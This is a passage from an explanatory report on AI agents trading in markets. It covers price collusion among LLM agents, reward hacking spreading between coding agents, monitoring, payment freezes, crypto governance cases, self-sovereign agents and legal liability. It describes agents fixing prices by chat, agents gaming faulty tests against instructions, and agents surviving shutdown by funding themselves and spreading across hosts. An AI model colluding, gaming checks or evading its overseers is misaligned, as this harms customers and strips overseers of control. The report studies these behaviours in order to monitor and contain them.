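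Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple pricing programs can learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error that records how profitable each price has been after each combination of past prices. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

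Sceptics doubted that businesses would use such programs because they need long, costly training and a competitor can exploit them. A language model needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it past prices and its own sales, but did not give it the demand formula, mention collusion or let it contact its rival. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level, and a later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

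The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. One version warned agents not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents given either version set high prices, but those given the first set higher ones, and their combined profits were close to a monopolist's. An overseer reading either version would find no mention of price fixing.

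Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high by going back to earlier rounds and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average for a product that cost $1, so concern about price wars explains part of the behaviour but probably not all of it.

When agents can talk, they may collude openly. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to fix prices in a simulated auction, without being told to. One wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle." The agents were instructed only to maximise profit, so the test does not show what they would do if told to obey competition law.

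### What makes collusion harder

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that collusion weakens when sellers differ from one another, as they usually do in practice. Its experiments used an open DeepSeek model and the same demand formula as in the example above. Two identical agents told to value future profit settled at $1.80, or 22 per cent above the competitive price. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one of the two cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when only one could see the other's past prices. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices did not settle.

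Differences in model size had almost no effect. A larger and a smaller DeepSeek model raised prices to 21 per cent above the competitive level, with the smaller model following the larger one. *LLM Collusion*, a theoretical paper by Cao and Hu (2026), examines how two sellers that rely on the same model can come to collude.

Adding sellers also seemed to help, but the study's percentages overstate the effect. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. The last column of this table recalculates it from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

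| Sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47 | Increase over the recalculated competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers overcharged as much as two did, and five still charged well above the competitive price. The five never settled on a stable price. The $1.51 is the average of the lowest final price in each run, so customers of the other four sellers paid more.

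The researchers repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, and its high prices looked less fragile. Two identical agents charged $2.31, more than a monopolist would. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level when the agents differed in patience, and 42 per cent above it when they differed in what they could see. Under the demand formula, each seller charging $2.31 would make a profit of only about $24 per 100 possible customers, compared with $22 under competition. Customers would be much worse off for little gain to the sellers, so an overseer who looked only for unusual profits could miss the high prices.

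Telling the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion brought the price down to $1.04. At that price, each seller would make a profit of about $2 per 100 possible customers, so few businesses would choose to give their agents this instruction. Each of these tests had only five runs.

### Whether this would happen in real markets

Sellers in laboratory experiments can collude more easily than real ones. Their costs and demand stay fixed for hundreds of rounds, they see every rival's price, and no new competitors enter. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all the research covers two sellers, while both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that real sellers usually don't know their competitors' costs, which they would need to work out the price at which a market should settle.

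The missing information is the weaker objection, because the agents in Fish and colleagues' study found high prices by trial and error without being given the demand formula either. The stable conditions are a bigger concern, because pairs of identical agents in Keppo and colleagues' study took an average of 195 rounds to settle, and a real market might change several times before then.

Researchers have studied older pricing software in real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Another study found pricing patterns on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. These findings suggest that the problem is not confined to laboratory experiments, but they do not show that language models are raising prices now.

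Collusion could be easier or harder to sustain in markets where agents buy small services. Sellers on x402 state their price in reply to any request, so rivals can check one another's prices within seconds and respond quickly to a cut. But a new seller needs little more than a server and a wallet, and could undercut a group whose prices were too high, provided buyers' agents looked beyond the first offer.

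### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up misconduct by seeing one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming tasks. Each task included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

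In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, while 64 planted agents always behaved honestly. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

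Agents near one another might have cheated for some shared reason, so the comparison between neighbours does not by itself prove copying. Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence because they changed only what an agent saw. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 44 per cent of the time when the team's shared record contained no cheat, and 96 per cent of the time after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted.

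Rejecting cheats had a limited effect on other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. The record may have shown them how to cheat as well as that the cheat had been rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted.

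The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. All the network experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the agents in those networks cheated on a second problem, so cheating did not always carry over from one problem to the next.

None of this involved trade, and a programming task that cannot be done honestly is unusual. But agents in a marketplace may see similar examples. A seller's agent that can read competitors' listings and reviews might notice that a competitor with fake reviews gets more orders, and nobody has tested whether it would use fake reviews too. Until someone tests this, a marketplace should remove fake reviews and fraudulent listings rather than leave them up with a warning label.

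### What to monitor once agents are trading

Tests before release cannot cover every combination of agents that will meet in a market, so an overseer also has to watch for collusion while the agents trade. The most useful things to monitor are prices, messages and the models that sellers use.

**Prices.** The basic measure is how far the actual price *p* is above the competitive price *p*c:

(*p* − *p*c) / *p*c

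Finding *p* is easy on x402, because an overseer can request quotes without buying. Finding *p*c is harder, since sellers rarely publish their costs. For a service that resells a language model's answers, the model developer's price list gives a reasonable estimate of the main cost. For other services, an overseer can check whether prices fall when costs fall or a new seller arrives, and seek an explanation if they don't.

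How sellers respond to a price cut is better evidence of collusion than high prices or prices that move together, since both may result from a cost increase that all sellers face. Matching a cut is ordinary competition. It is more suspicious if rivals cut sharply and then all return to the old price as soon as the first seller does. A marketplace could test for this in a simulation with copies of the sellers' agents, without disturbing real customers.

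A platform that carries messages between agents can store them and search them for talk of future prices or promises not to undercut. Such a search would have detected the auction agents that agreed to ask for 63. It would find nothing in the experiments by Calvano's and Fish's teams, where the sellers never communicated. On an open protocol, a facilitator sees payments but usually not the related messages, so an overseer would have to get those from the agents' operators.

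An overseer should ask sellers which model sets their prices, who supplies the pricing software and what data it has about competitors. It should count models from the same family as one, given how easily the larger and smaller DeepSeek models colluded. Using different models doesn't guarantee competition, since Fish and colleagues still found high prices when sellers used different pricing agents. But when many sellers share a model, an update by its developer can change all their prices on the same day. The overseer should rerun the tests after each update, because GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek behaved very differently under the same instructions.

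## Stopping or reversing trade when no one runs the market

An overseer who finds sellers colluding, or an agent sending its principal's money to a thief, may have only minutes to act. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon could suspend the account and hold the money. Without a platform, the overseer has to find another party that the trade depends on. Stopping the next payment is usually easier than reversing the last one, because stopping a payment only takes a refusal, while reversing one requires power over money that someone else now controls.

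### The control points that remain

| Control point | What it can stop | How fast | On whose order | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal or operator | The agent's future spending | Seconds, once someone notices the problem | Its own | Unfinished work, or goods paid for and never collected |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its coin out of a given wallet | Seconds after deciding, but the decision may take weeks | Usually a court, police force or sanctions authority | An innocent holder cannot spend the money |
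| Facilitator | Payments it would have submitted | At once | Its own, or a legal order | A seller loses sales |
| Exchange | Its customers' deposits, withdrawals and conversions into ordinary money | Minutes | Its own, or a legal order | Customers cannot reach their savings |
| Hosting company | Software on its servers | Minutes, once it has found the right account | Its own, or a legal order | A customer's whole service goes offline |
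| Model provider | Agents that use its models over the internet | Minutes, once it has found the right account | Its own, or a legal order | All of a customer's agents stop, perhaps halfway through a purchase |

The principal is the only party here that can act without anyone's permission, provided it holds the wallet's key. Even if the principal switches off the agent, any x402 authorisation the agent has already signed stays valid until it expires, and whoever holds it can still collect. The principal can make these outstanding authorisations fail by moving the remaining money to a new wallet. To do this in an emergency, it needs a copy of the key somewhere the agent cannot reach.

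The coin's issuer has the most power over other people's wallets. To freeze one, it adds the wallet's address to a list in the coin's smart contract, which then rejects transfers from that address. Freezing doesn't return the money to anyone, but Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to the victim.

Issuers have a good reason to wait for an order before freezing wallets. Suppose thieves own 10 of 100,000 wallets, and an automatic system flags 99 per cent of the thieves' wallets and 0.1 per cent of the honest ones. It would freeze about 10 wallets owned by thieves and 100 owned by honest people. But while the issuer waits, a thief can swap the stablecoins for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

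A freeze can miss a large share of stolen assets. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) reports that the theft of about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026 set off a worldwide freeze of billions of dollars in stolen assets, but that issuers may be unable to freeze an estimated $2.4 billion in Bitcoin and ether. That is about 38 per cent of the amount stolen.

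Binance also used its control over its own exchange to halt deposits and withdrawals while it worked with police, issuers and blockchain investigators, according to Combs (2026) in *Binance investigating potential security issue, freezes deposits and withdrawals*. Digital Journal's *Binance says resuming withdrawals after major hack* (2026) reports that the exchange began reopening withdrawals in stages on 1 November, starting with Bitcoin. Customers who had nothing to do with the theft could not withdraw their money for at least two days.

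Facilitators have less control over trade, because a seller turned away by one can take the same signed authorisation to another, or submit it without one and pay the network fee. Still, three companies handle most x402 payments on Base, so a joint refusal would disrupt trade there for a while. Coinbase has also run the computers that order transactions on the Base blockchain, so it could delay a payment, although a determined user can submit the transaction through Ethereum instead.

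Hosting companies and model providers can stop the agent itself, but they need to know which customer's account is behind the wallet, and often only the principal or operator can tell them. A marketplace that lists agents could ask each operator in advance to name its host, its model provider and a contact who can be reached at night.

### One disputed payment of $500

Suppose an agent pays $500 for a cleaned-up customer database and receives a file of blank rows. The principal notices an hour later.

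If the agent bought through a platform, the platform probably still has the money. It can look at the file, cancel the payment and return the $500. If the seller has already withdrawn the money, the platform can deduct it from the seller's later earnings or bear the loss itself. If the seller objects that the buyer swapped the file, a person at the platform has to decide whom to believe.

If the agent paid in USDC over x402, the money reached the seller within seconds. The facilitator can refuse to process the seller's next sale but cannot reverse this one. The principal can ask the seller for a refund. Circle can freeze the seller's wallet, but it is unlikely to do so over a $500 dispute without a legal order, and a freeze would not return the money to the principal. If the seller sends the USDC to an exchange, a court could order the exchange to hold it and identify the account's owner.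 A lawyer would cost more than $500, so most principals would give up.

In a market with no one in charge, the agent might have put $500 worth of ether into an escrow contract that released the money as soon as a file arrived. If the code allows three days for complaints, the principal can send the case to whoever the code names as judge, but otherwise no one can reverse the payment.

Circle can freeze the address of an escrow contract that holds USDC. But if 2,000 buyers each have $500 in the contract, freezing it over one disputed sale would lock up $1 million. A principal who wants to be able to reverse a purchase therefore has to arrange this beforehand, by choosing a payment method with refunds or a contract with a complaint period.

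### How Ethereum's users reversed The DAO theft

When enough money is at stake, the people who run a blockchain's computers can agree to change the record. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 to rescue an investment fund called The DAO. The name is short for decentralised autonomous organisation, the general term for a group that holds funds and makes decisions through smart contracts. The fund raised about 12 million ether, about a seventh of all ether then in existence, worth around $150 million. Investors received tokens to vote on projects.

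Investors could also leave by moving their share into a separate "child" fund. The contract sent a departing investor's ether before it reduced that investor's balance, so a program could request the same money repeatedly. On 17 June 2016, someone used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether. The code blocked withdrawals from the new child fund for about four weeks, which gave others time to respond. Volunteers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

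Developers first proposed that miners, who at the time added new entries to Ethereum's record, ignore any transaction that moved the stolen ether. They dropped this plan when researchers found that attackers could use the change to overload the network. The second plan was a "hard fork", a rule change that everyone has to install to stay on the same record. It would move the ether from The DAO and its child funds into a refund contract and leave all other transactions unchanged.

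No one had the authority to decide whether to fork. In an online poll that weighted votes by ether, about 87 per cent supported the fork, but the voters held only around 5 per cent of all ether. Developers then published software that included the change, and miners, exchanges and ordinary users each chose whether to run it. Most did on 20 July 2016, and investors could then claim one ether for every 100 tokens.

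Some refused and kept using the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money. Under The DAO's terms, the code overrode any description of it, so some of them argued that the attacker had only used the contract as written. Others feared that the precedent could lead a government to demand the same favour that one fund's investors had received. Critics also pointed to the low turnout and to the ties between leading developers and The DAO. Supporters answered that the record belongs to its users, who may agree to correct a theft.

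The DAO rescue has proved a weaker precedent than either side expected. In 2017, a user accidentally disabled shared code behind many wallets made by the company Parity, which locked up about half a million ether. Ether holders voted against a rescue the next year, and developers never made the change. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people called for Ethereum to undo the theft. Developers explained that this was impractical because the stolen ether was already moving through other wallets and services, so a reversal would have undone strangers' trades too. The DAO's investors were lucky that the money stayed in place for four weeks, whereas an agent's supplier can spend its earnings in seconds.

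### What the Tornado Cash case settled

Tornado Cash became a test of whether a government can stop a smart contract that has no administrator. It is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Many people deposit the same amount into one contract. Each person can later withdraw to a new wallet by supplying a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up the power to change the main contracts.

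The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 over money laundering by criminals including North Korean hackers. The order covered wallet addresses and the service's website, and it banned Americans from any dealings with the service, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024).

The contracts kept running, but the businesses around them mostly complied. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC in the sanctioned addresses. For a time, most of Ethereum's new blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions, came through firms that left out Tornado Cash payments. This slowed its users more than it stopped them. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if a share *s* of blocks excludes a transaction, the average wait is about

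12 / (1 − *s*) seconds.

When three-quarters of blocks exclude a transaction, its average wait rises from 12 seconds to 48. Even when 99 per cent exclude it, the wait is only 20 minutes. A majority could shut the transaction out completely by also rejecting other people's blocks that contained it, but that would be a much more aggressive step.

Six users sued, arguing that the sanctions law covers only "property" and that contracts nobody can change are not property. They lost at first. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the district court deferred to OFAC's definition of property. The court also found that the DAO running Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because it earned revenue from them.

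The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. It held that nobody can own the unchangeable contracts because nobody can exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024)). Even their creators cannot control them (600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024)). The ruling interprets one statute and does not cover contracts that somebody can still change, so it gives little protection to the many agent markets with an administrator's key.

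OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. According to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*, this made a similar case in another appeals court moot, so the court never ruled on the question.

Prosecutors meanwhile indicted two of the developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023 (DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026)). On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). Storm has asked the judge for an acquittal. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a retrial on the other two charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison, is due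 to begin on 26 April 2027.

A conviction cannot stop the contracts, but it may discourage other developers from releasing code they cannot control. It could also discourage people from writing harmless privacy software.

Users learned another consequence of having no administrator in December 2026, when the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that attackers with today's computers could break a cryptographic system behind Tornado Cash and similar privacy tools. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe, according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026).

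Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Assume it's cooked* reports that Tornado Cash held about $491 million and that the researcher Justin Drake saw a "material chance" that one forged proof could empty it. Nobody can patch the contracts, so the foundation could only advise users to withdraw. If the contracts had an administrator, that person could have moved everyone's money to a safer contract, but a court could also have ordered them to freeze it.

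### The case for systems that nobody can censor

Some users want a market with no control point, though most of this section treats that as a problem. Allen and colleagues describe a censorship-resistant system as one that remains available to users even when some of the people running it are hostile. They trace the idea to the "cypherpunk" movement, whose tradition also produced end-to-end encrypted messaging. Few people would now want a company to be able to read and block all their private messages, and supporters of censorship resistance think the same about payments.

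Payment companies sometimes cut off people whom no court has found guilty of anything. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had been publishing US diplomatic cables, without a court order. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine in order to hide the recipients' identities from Russia. Platforms also make mistakes, and some Mechanical Turk workers have lost their accounts as a result.

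A control point is also a security risk. If one key can pause a contract or redirect its funds, a thief who copies the key or a bribed employee can do the same. A contract with no such key avoids this risk.

These arguments are strong for someone whose government or bank treats them unfairly, but much weaker for a company whose agent buys weather data and could easily pay another way. The same protection covers thieves, whose victims have no one to appeal to. It seems reasonable to leave the basic payment network open to everyone while expecting marketplaces, wallet companies and large escrow contracts to have some way to stop trades. People who need an uncensorable payment could still make one, and customers of ordinary marketplaces would have someone to ask for help.

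### Agents that pay for their own running

*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers what happens if an agent that needs stopping has no owner paying its bills. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acts without ongoing human involvement and can obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep running. It divides the path from today's agents to self-sovereign ones into four levels.

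| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools, using accounts and money from a human sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2 | Control its own funds and earn enough to cover its costs | Its host shuts down the server, however much money it has |
| 3 | Continue on other servers when it loses one | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
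| 4 | Also change its own methods and software as conditions change | No single organisation can |

The threshold for the second level is that expected revenue over some period, E[*R*], at least covers operating cost, *C*:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*

An agent's costs include the model, paid tools, servers, network fees and failed attempts. The paper cites a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites a model developer's figure of roughly a dollar an hour to run an agent, or about $168 a week. If both figures applied to the same agent, about $32 would be left for all other costs. The figures come from different systems, so they show only that an agent doing simple work could conceivably break even.

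The paper acknowledges that no fully self-sovereign agent exists. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, is among the closest. Most such projects rely on a single source of income, typically issuing a joke cryptocurrency, so one change in a platform's rules could end that income. The paper also cites a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects. That 2025 result probably understates what agents can now earn. Long periods of unsupervised work remain a separate problem, because an early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it.

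An agent like this depends on servers, a model and a currency that others supply, and any of those suppliers can refuse to serve it. The paper argues that an agent could get around this by spreading itself over many suppliers and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer without ruling them out. This is partly right. An agent that used a downloaded model would not need a model provider, and one that held ether would not need a stablecoin issuer. But ether's price swings could wipe out a thin profit margin, and the agent would still have to rent computers. Several hosts would have to act at about the same time to stop it.

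Developers' self-interest may also limit an agent's growth. The paper expects early versions to share a wallet with their developer, who wants the income and can stop the agent from expanding by withdrawing the money. For agents whose developer has lost interest or disappeared, the paper suggests that hosts watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental and that authorities be able to freeze the agent's funds. Because freezing works only for money that an issuer or exchange controls, relying on hosts would be more dependable, although their monitoring would also flag ordinary companies that rent servers automatically.

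### Sealing an agent market off from the rest of the economy

Another approach is to design the market so that its failures cannot do much damage outside it. Tomašev and colleagues classify agent markets by whether anyone planned them and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events in the market affect the human economy and vice versa.

| | Mostly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Microsoft's simulated marketplace, where all the money was imaginary | Anthropic's staff market, where agents traded real belongings on $100 budgets |
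| Unplanned | Agents swapping credits that nobody outside accepts | Agents buying services with USDC over x402 |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading by default for unplanned, permeable agent markets. They argue for building in safeguards beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reads the first one. High-risk industries might require agents to pass tests in a sealed market first.

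Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold credits worth $5 million, and the market's operator exchanges at most $10,000 of them a day. If a fault makes the credits worthless overnight, outsiders who deal only in dollars are barely affected. But the agents' principals bear the whole loss, and if they all try to cash out beforehand, the last of them waits 500 days. A completely sealed market would spare outsiders even the small effect, but as Tomašev and colleagues point out, nobody could use it to buy anything.

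This approach also needs someone to run the exchange and enforce its limit, which restores central control. If agents can transfer the credits freely on a blockchain, outsiders can avoid the limit by setting up an unofficial exchange. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property that no single party controls. A marketplace that sealed itself off alone would probably lose business to one that didn't, so the approach is most practical where a regulator or a large company can set the same rule for everyone.

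### Trading halts since the 2010 flash crash

Tomašev and colleagues cite as a warning the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour. At the worst point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent. A large automated sale of futures contracts, which are bets on later prices, had taken place in a market full of fast trading programs, though researchers disagree about how much the fast programs were to blame. The Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in those futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. That evening, the stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those just before the plunge.

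The fall was too small to trigger the existing market-wide halts. US regulators and exchanges have since added a rule for individual shares and tightened the market-wide one.

| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual share | The price reaches a limit, often 5 per cent from its average over the last five minutes, and stays there for 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes |
| Whole market | The S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent | 15 minutes, except late in the day |
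| Whole market | The index falls 20 per cent in a day | The rest of the day |

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, trading resumed in an orderly way, but nobody can say what would have happened without a pause. Halts can also add to confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading, and some of the funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

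Software triggers these halts, but they work because particular organisations have authority over the market. The exchange that lists a share declares the pause, and every other US exchange has to obey it. If only one exchange stopped, traders would go to another. Officials can also cancel trades, and an exchange runs an auction to restart trading at a sensible price.

A smart contract can halt itself without anyone's approval. For example, its code could stop all withdrawals for an hour once $10,000 has left within an hour. If the contract held $1 million, a thief who found a flaw would get only about $10,000 before the halt. However, the flaw would remain, so the thief could return after the hour. A prankster could also trigger the halt by depositing $10,000 and withdrawing it, for a few cents in fees. Someone therefore has to tell a theft from a prank and repair the code. The halt would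 also not affect any other contract.

The dispute panels that Chaffer proposes could stop or reverse trades, and their human members could overturn unfair automatic penalties. But a panel that takes a day to meet would be too slow to stop an agent that empties a wallet in a minute.

A quicker arrangement is to give any two of five named people a limited power to pause a contract. The pause could block new purchases while still letting customers withdraw money not committed to a sale, and it could expire after 72 hours unless a larger group renewed it. The five could not take anyone's money, so a stolen key or a bad order would do less harm. But a thief exploiting a flaw in the withdrawal code could continue during the pause, so a contract that holds a lot of money would also need an hourly limit on withdrawals. Before relying on this arrangement, an overseer should ask for the five names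 and test whether two of them can be reached at night.

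## Deciding who answers for an agent's transactions

Freezing a wallet or pausing a contract does not decide who bears the loss. A seller with an unpaid bill, or a homeowner whose property a hired worker has damaged, needs a person or company to sue. They cannot sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and the money in its wallet belongs to someone else.

### When a purchase binds the principal

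US law has covered contracts made by software since long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the act. New York is the exception, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes, but the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that applies there.

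Section 14 of UETA, which Minnesota enacted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, contains three rules. Two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. A program and an individual can form one if the individual freely does something they know, or should know, will make the program complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms in both cases.

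The act's official comments say that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. They describe an electronic agent as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw software that could learn and devise its own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

Suppose a user asks for 100 pens and the agent orders 1,000 for $4,000. UETA gives the user no right to cancel, because the user's own program made the mistake. It does let an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing an extra zero on a shop's website that offered no chance to correct it. The user with the pens has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually allows cancellation only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

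| What went wrong | Likely result under US contract law |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the request, and the order looked normal to the seller | The principal owes the $4,000 |
| The order exceeded a signed limit that the seller had received | The principal can probably cancel |
| The seller's false claims misled the agent | The principal can probably cancel, if it can prove the deception |
| A thief placed the order with a stolen key | The order was not the principal's act, so the principal owes nothing |

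A spending limit gives the principal better legal protection if the seller can see it, as with an AP2 mandate, than if it exists only in the wallet's settings. Even with a right to cancel, a principal who paid in stablecoins has to get the money back from the seller.

Singapore has a similar statute, and its highest court has ruled on mispriced trades made by software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused customers' accounts to buy ether from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Most of the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known, because the program only carried out his instructions. He had not known that anyone would trade by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. One judge disagreed because he thought any honest trader who saw those prices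 would have recognised the error at once.

The majority's test suits programs with fixed rules. No programmer decides in advance how a language model will respond to an offer of cheap pens, so a court would probably have to ask what the principal or operator knew when they deployed the agent. The dissenting judge's approach may be easier to apply to AI agents, because it depends on how the deal would look to a reasonable person.

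Separately, a bank may have to refund the principal. US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised card payments, often to $50. However, a debit payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, and it is unclear how this rule applies when the customer gave them to software. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Regulators are reportedly examining banks' liability policies for agents (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

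### A hedge at the wrong address

Contract law offers little help to someone harmed by a transaction they weren't party to. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent run by a property management company. The agent hires a worker through an online marketplace for $60 to cut down an overgrown hedge, but it sends the wrong house number. The worker follows the instructions and cuts down a neighbour's hedge, which will cost $6,000 to replace. The neighbour could consider suing five parties under US law.

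| Party | Why it might have to pay | Why the claim might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Cut the hedge without its owner's permission; an honest mistake is usually no defence | The worker may have no money or insurance |
| Landlord (principal) | Gave the worker careless directions through a tool | The landlord did nothing careless in person |
| Management company (operator) | Let the agent send out addresses without checking them | Reasonable checks might have missed the error |
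| Model developer | Supplied a defective product | The error may have come from the operator's records, and US courts have not settled whether software is a product |
| Marketplace | Failed to check the job or the requester | It did not write the listing, and US law often protects websites from liability for what users post |

The claim against the landlord raises the hardest legal question. An employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness on the job, even if the employer was careful, because the employee is a person who did something wrong. Software cannot be negligent in that sense, so the neighbour has to prove that the landlord was careless or persuade the court to treat the agent's instruction as the landlord's own. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law supports the second argument, since it calls programs "instrumentalities" of the people who use them.

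Jurist's commentary on RentAHuman suggests that a marketplace might escape liability by disclaiming it in its terms of service. The disclaimer may work against a worker or requester who accepted those terms, but the neighbour never accepted them. She would still have to show that the marketplace owed her a duty to check the job.

Her claim against the developer would be easier in the European Union, where the new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person with property damage would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. She would still have to show that the wrong address came from the model and not from the landlord's records.

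The neighbour would probably seek the money from the worker first, because the worker is the easiest to identify. Paying $6,000 would take the worker's income from a hundred such jobs. US law generally lets someone who unknowingly commits a wrong on another person's instructions recover the loss from that person, so the worker could claim the money from the landlord.

That claim is useless if nobody can find the landlord. The worker could instead claim against the management company, because someone who hires without disclosing that they act for another person is normally a party to the contract. The marketplace may also have card records that a court could order it to hand over. But if the requester used a rented account and paid from an anonymous wallet, the search could end there, and continuing it could easily cost more than $6,000. The worker would then bear the loss or, if the worker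 couldn't pay, the neighbour and her insurer would.

A marketplace can verify principals before their agents hire anyone, so that it can name them if an agent causes harm. If a marketplace skips this check and cannot name the principal, it seems reasonable to make the marketplace pay the damages itself, up to a fixed limit.

Criminal liability is harder to establish because many crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness. Jurist's commentary argues that this leaves a gap when an agent issues an unlawful instruction that its principal could not have predicted. The argument is most convincing the first time this happens. A principal who knows that the agent has done this before and lets it continue without supervision could be reckless.

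### When the principal is a DAO

The principal behind an agent may also be a group that never registered as a company, such as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Many DAOs issue tokens whose holders vote on how to use shared funds. US courts have disagreed about which holders are responsible when something goes wrong.

Ooki DAO ran a service for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Its founders first ran the service through a company, then handed control to token holders. One founder told the token holders that after the transfer, the founders could do nothing if regulators asked them to comply. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, settled with the founders and their company for $250,000 and sued the DAO for running an unregistered exchange. The agency delivered the legal papers through the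 DAO's help chat and posted them in its online forum.

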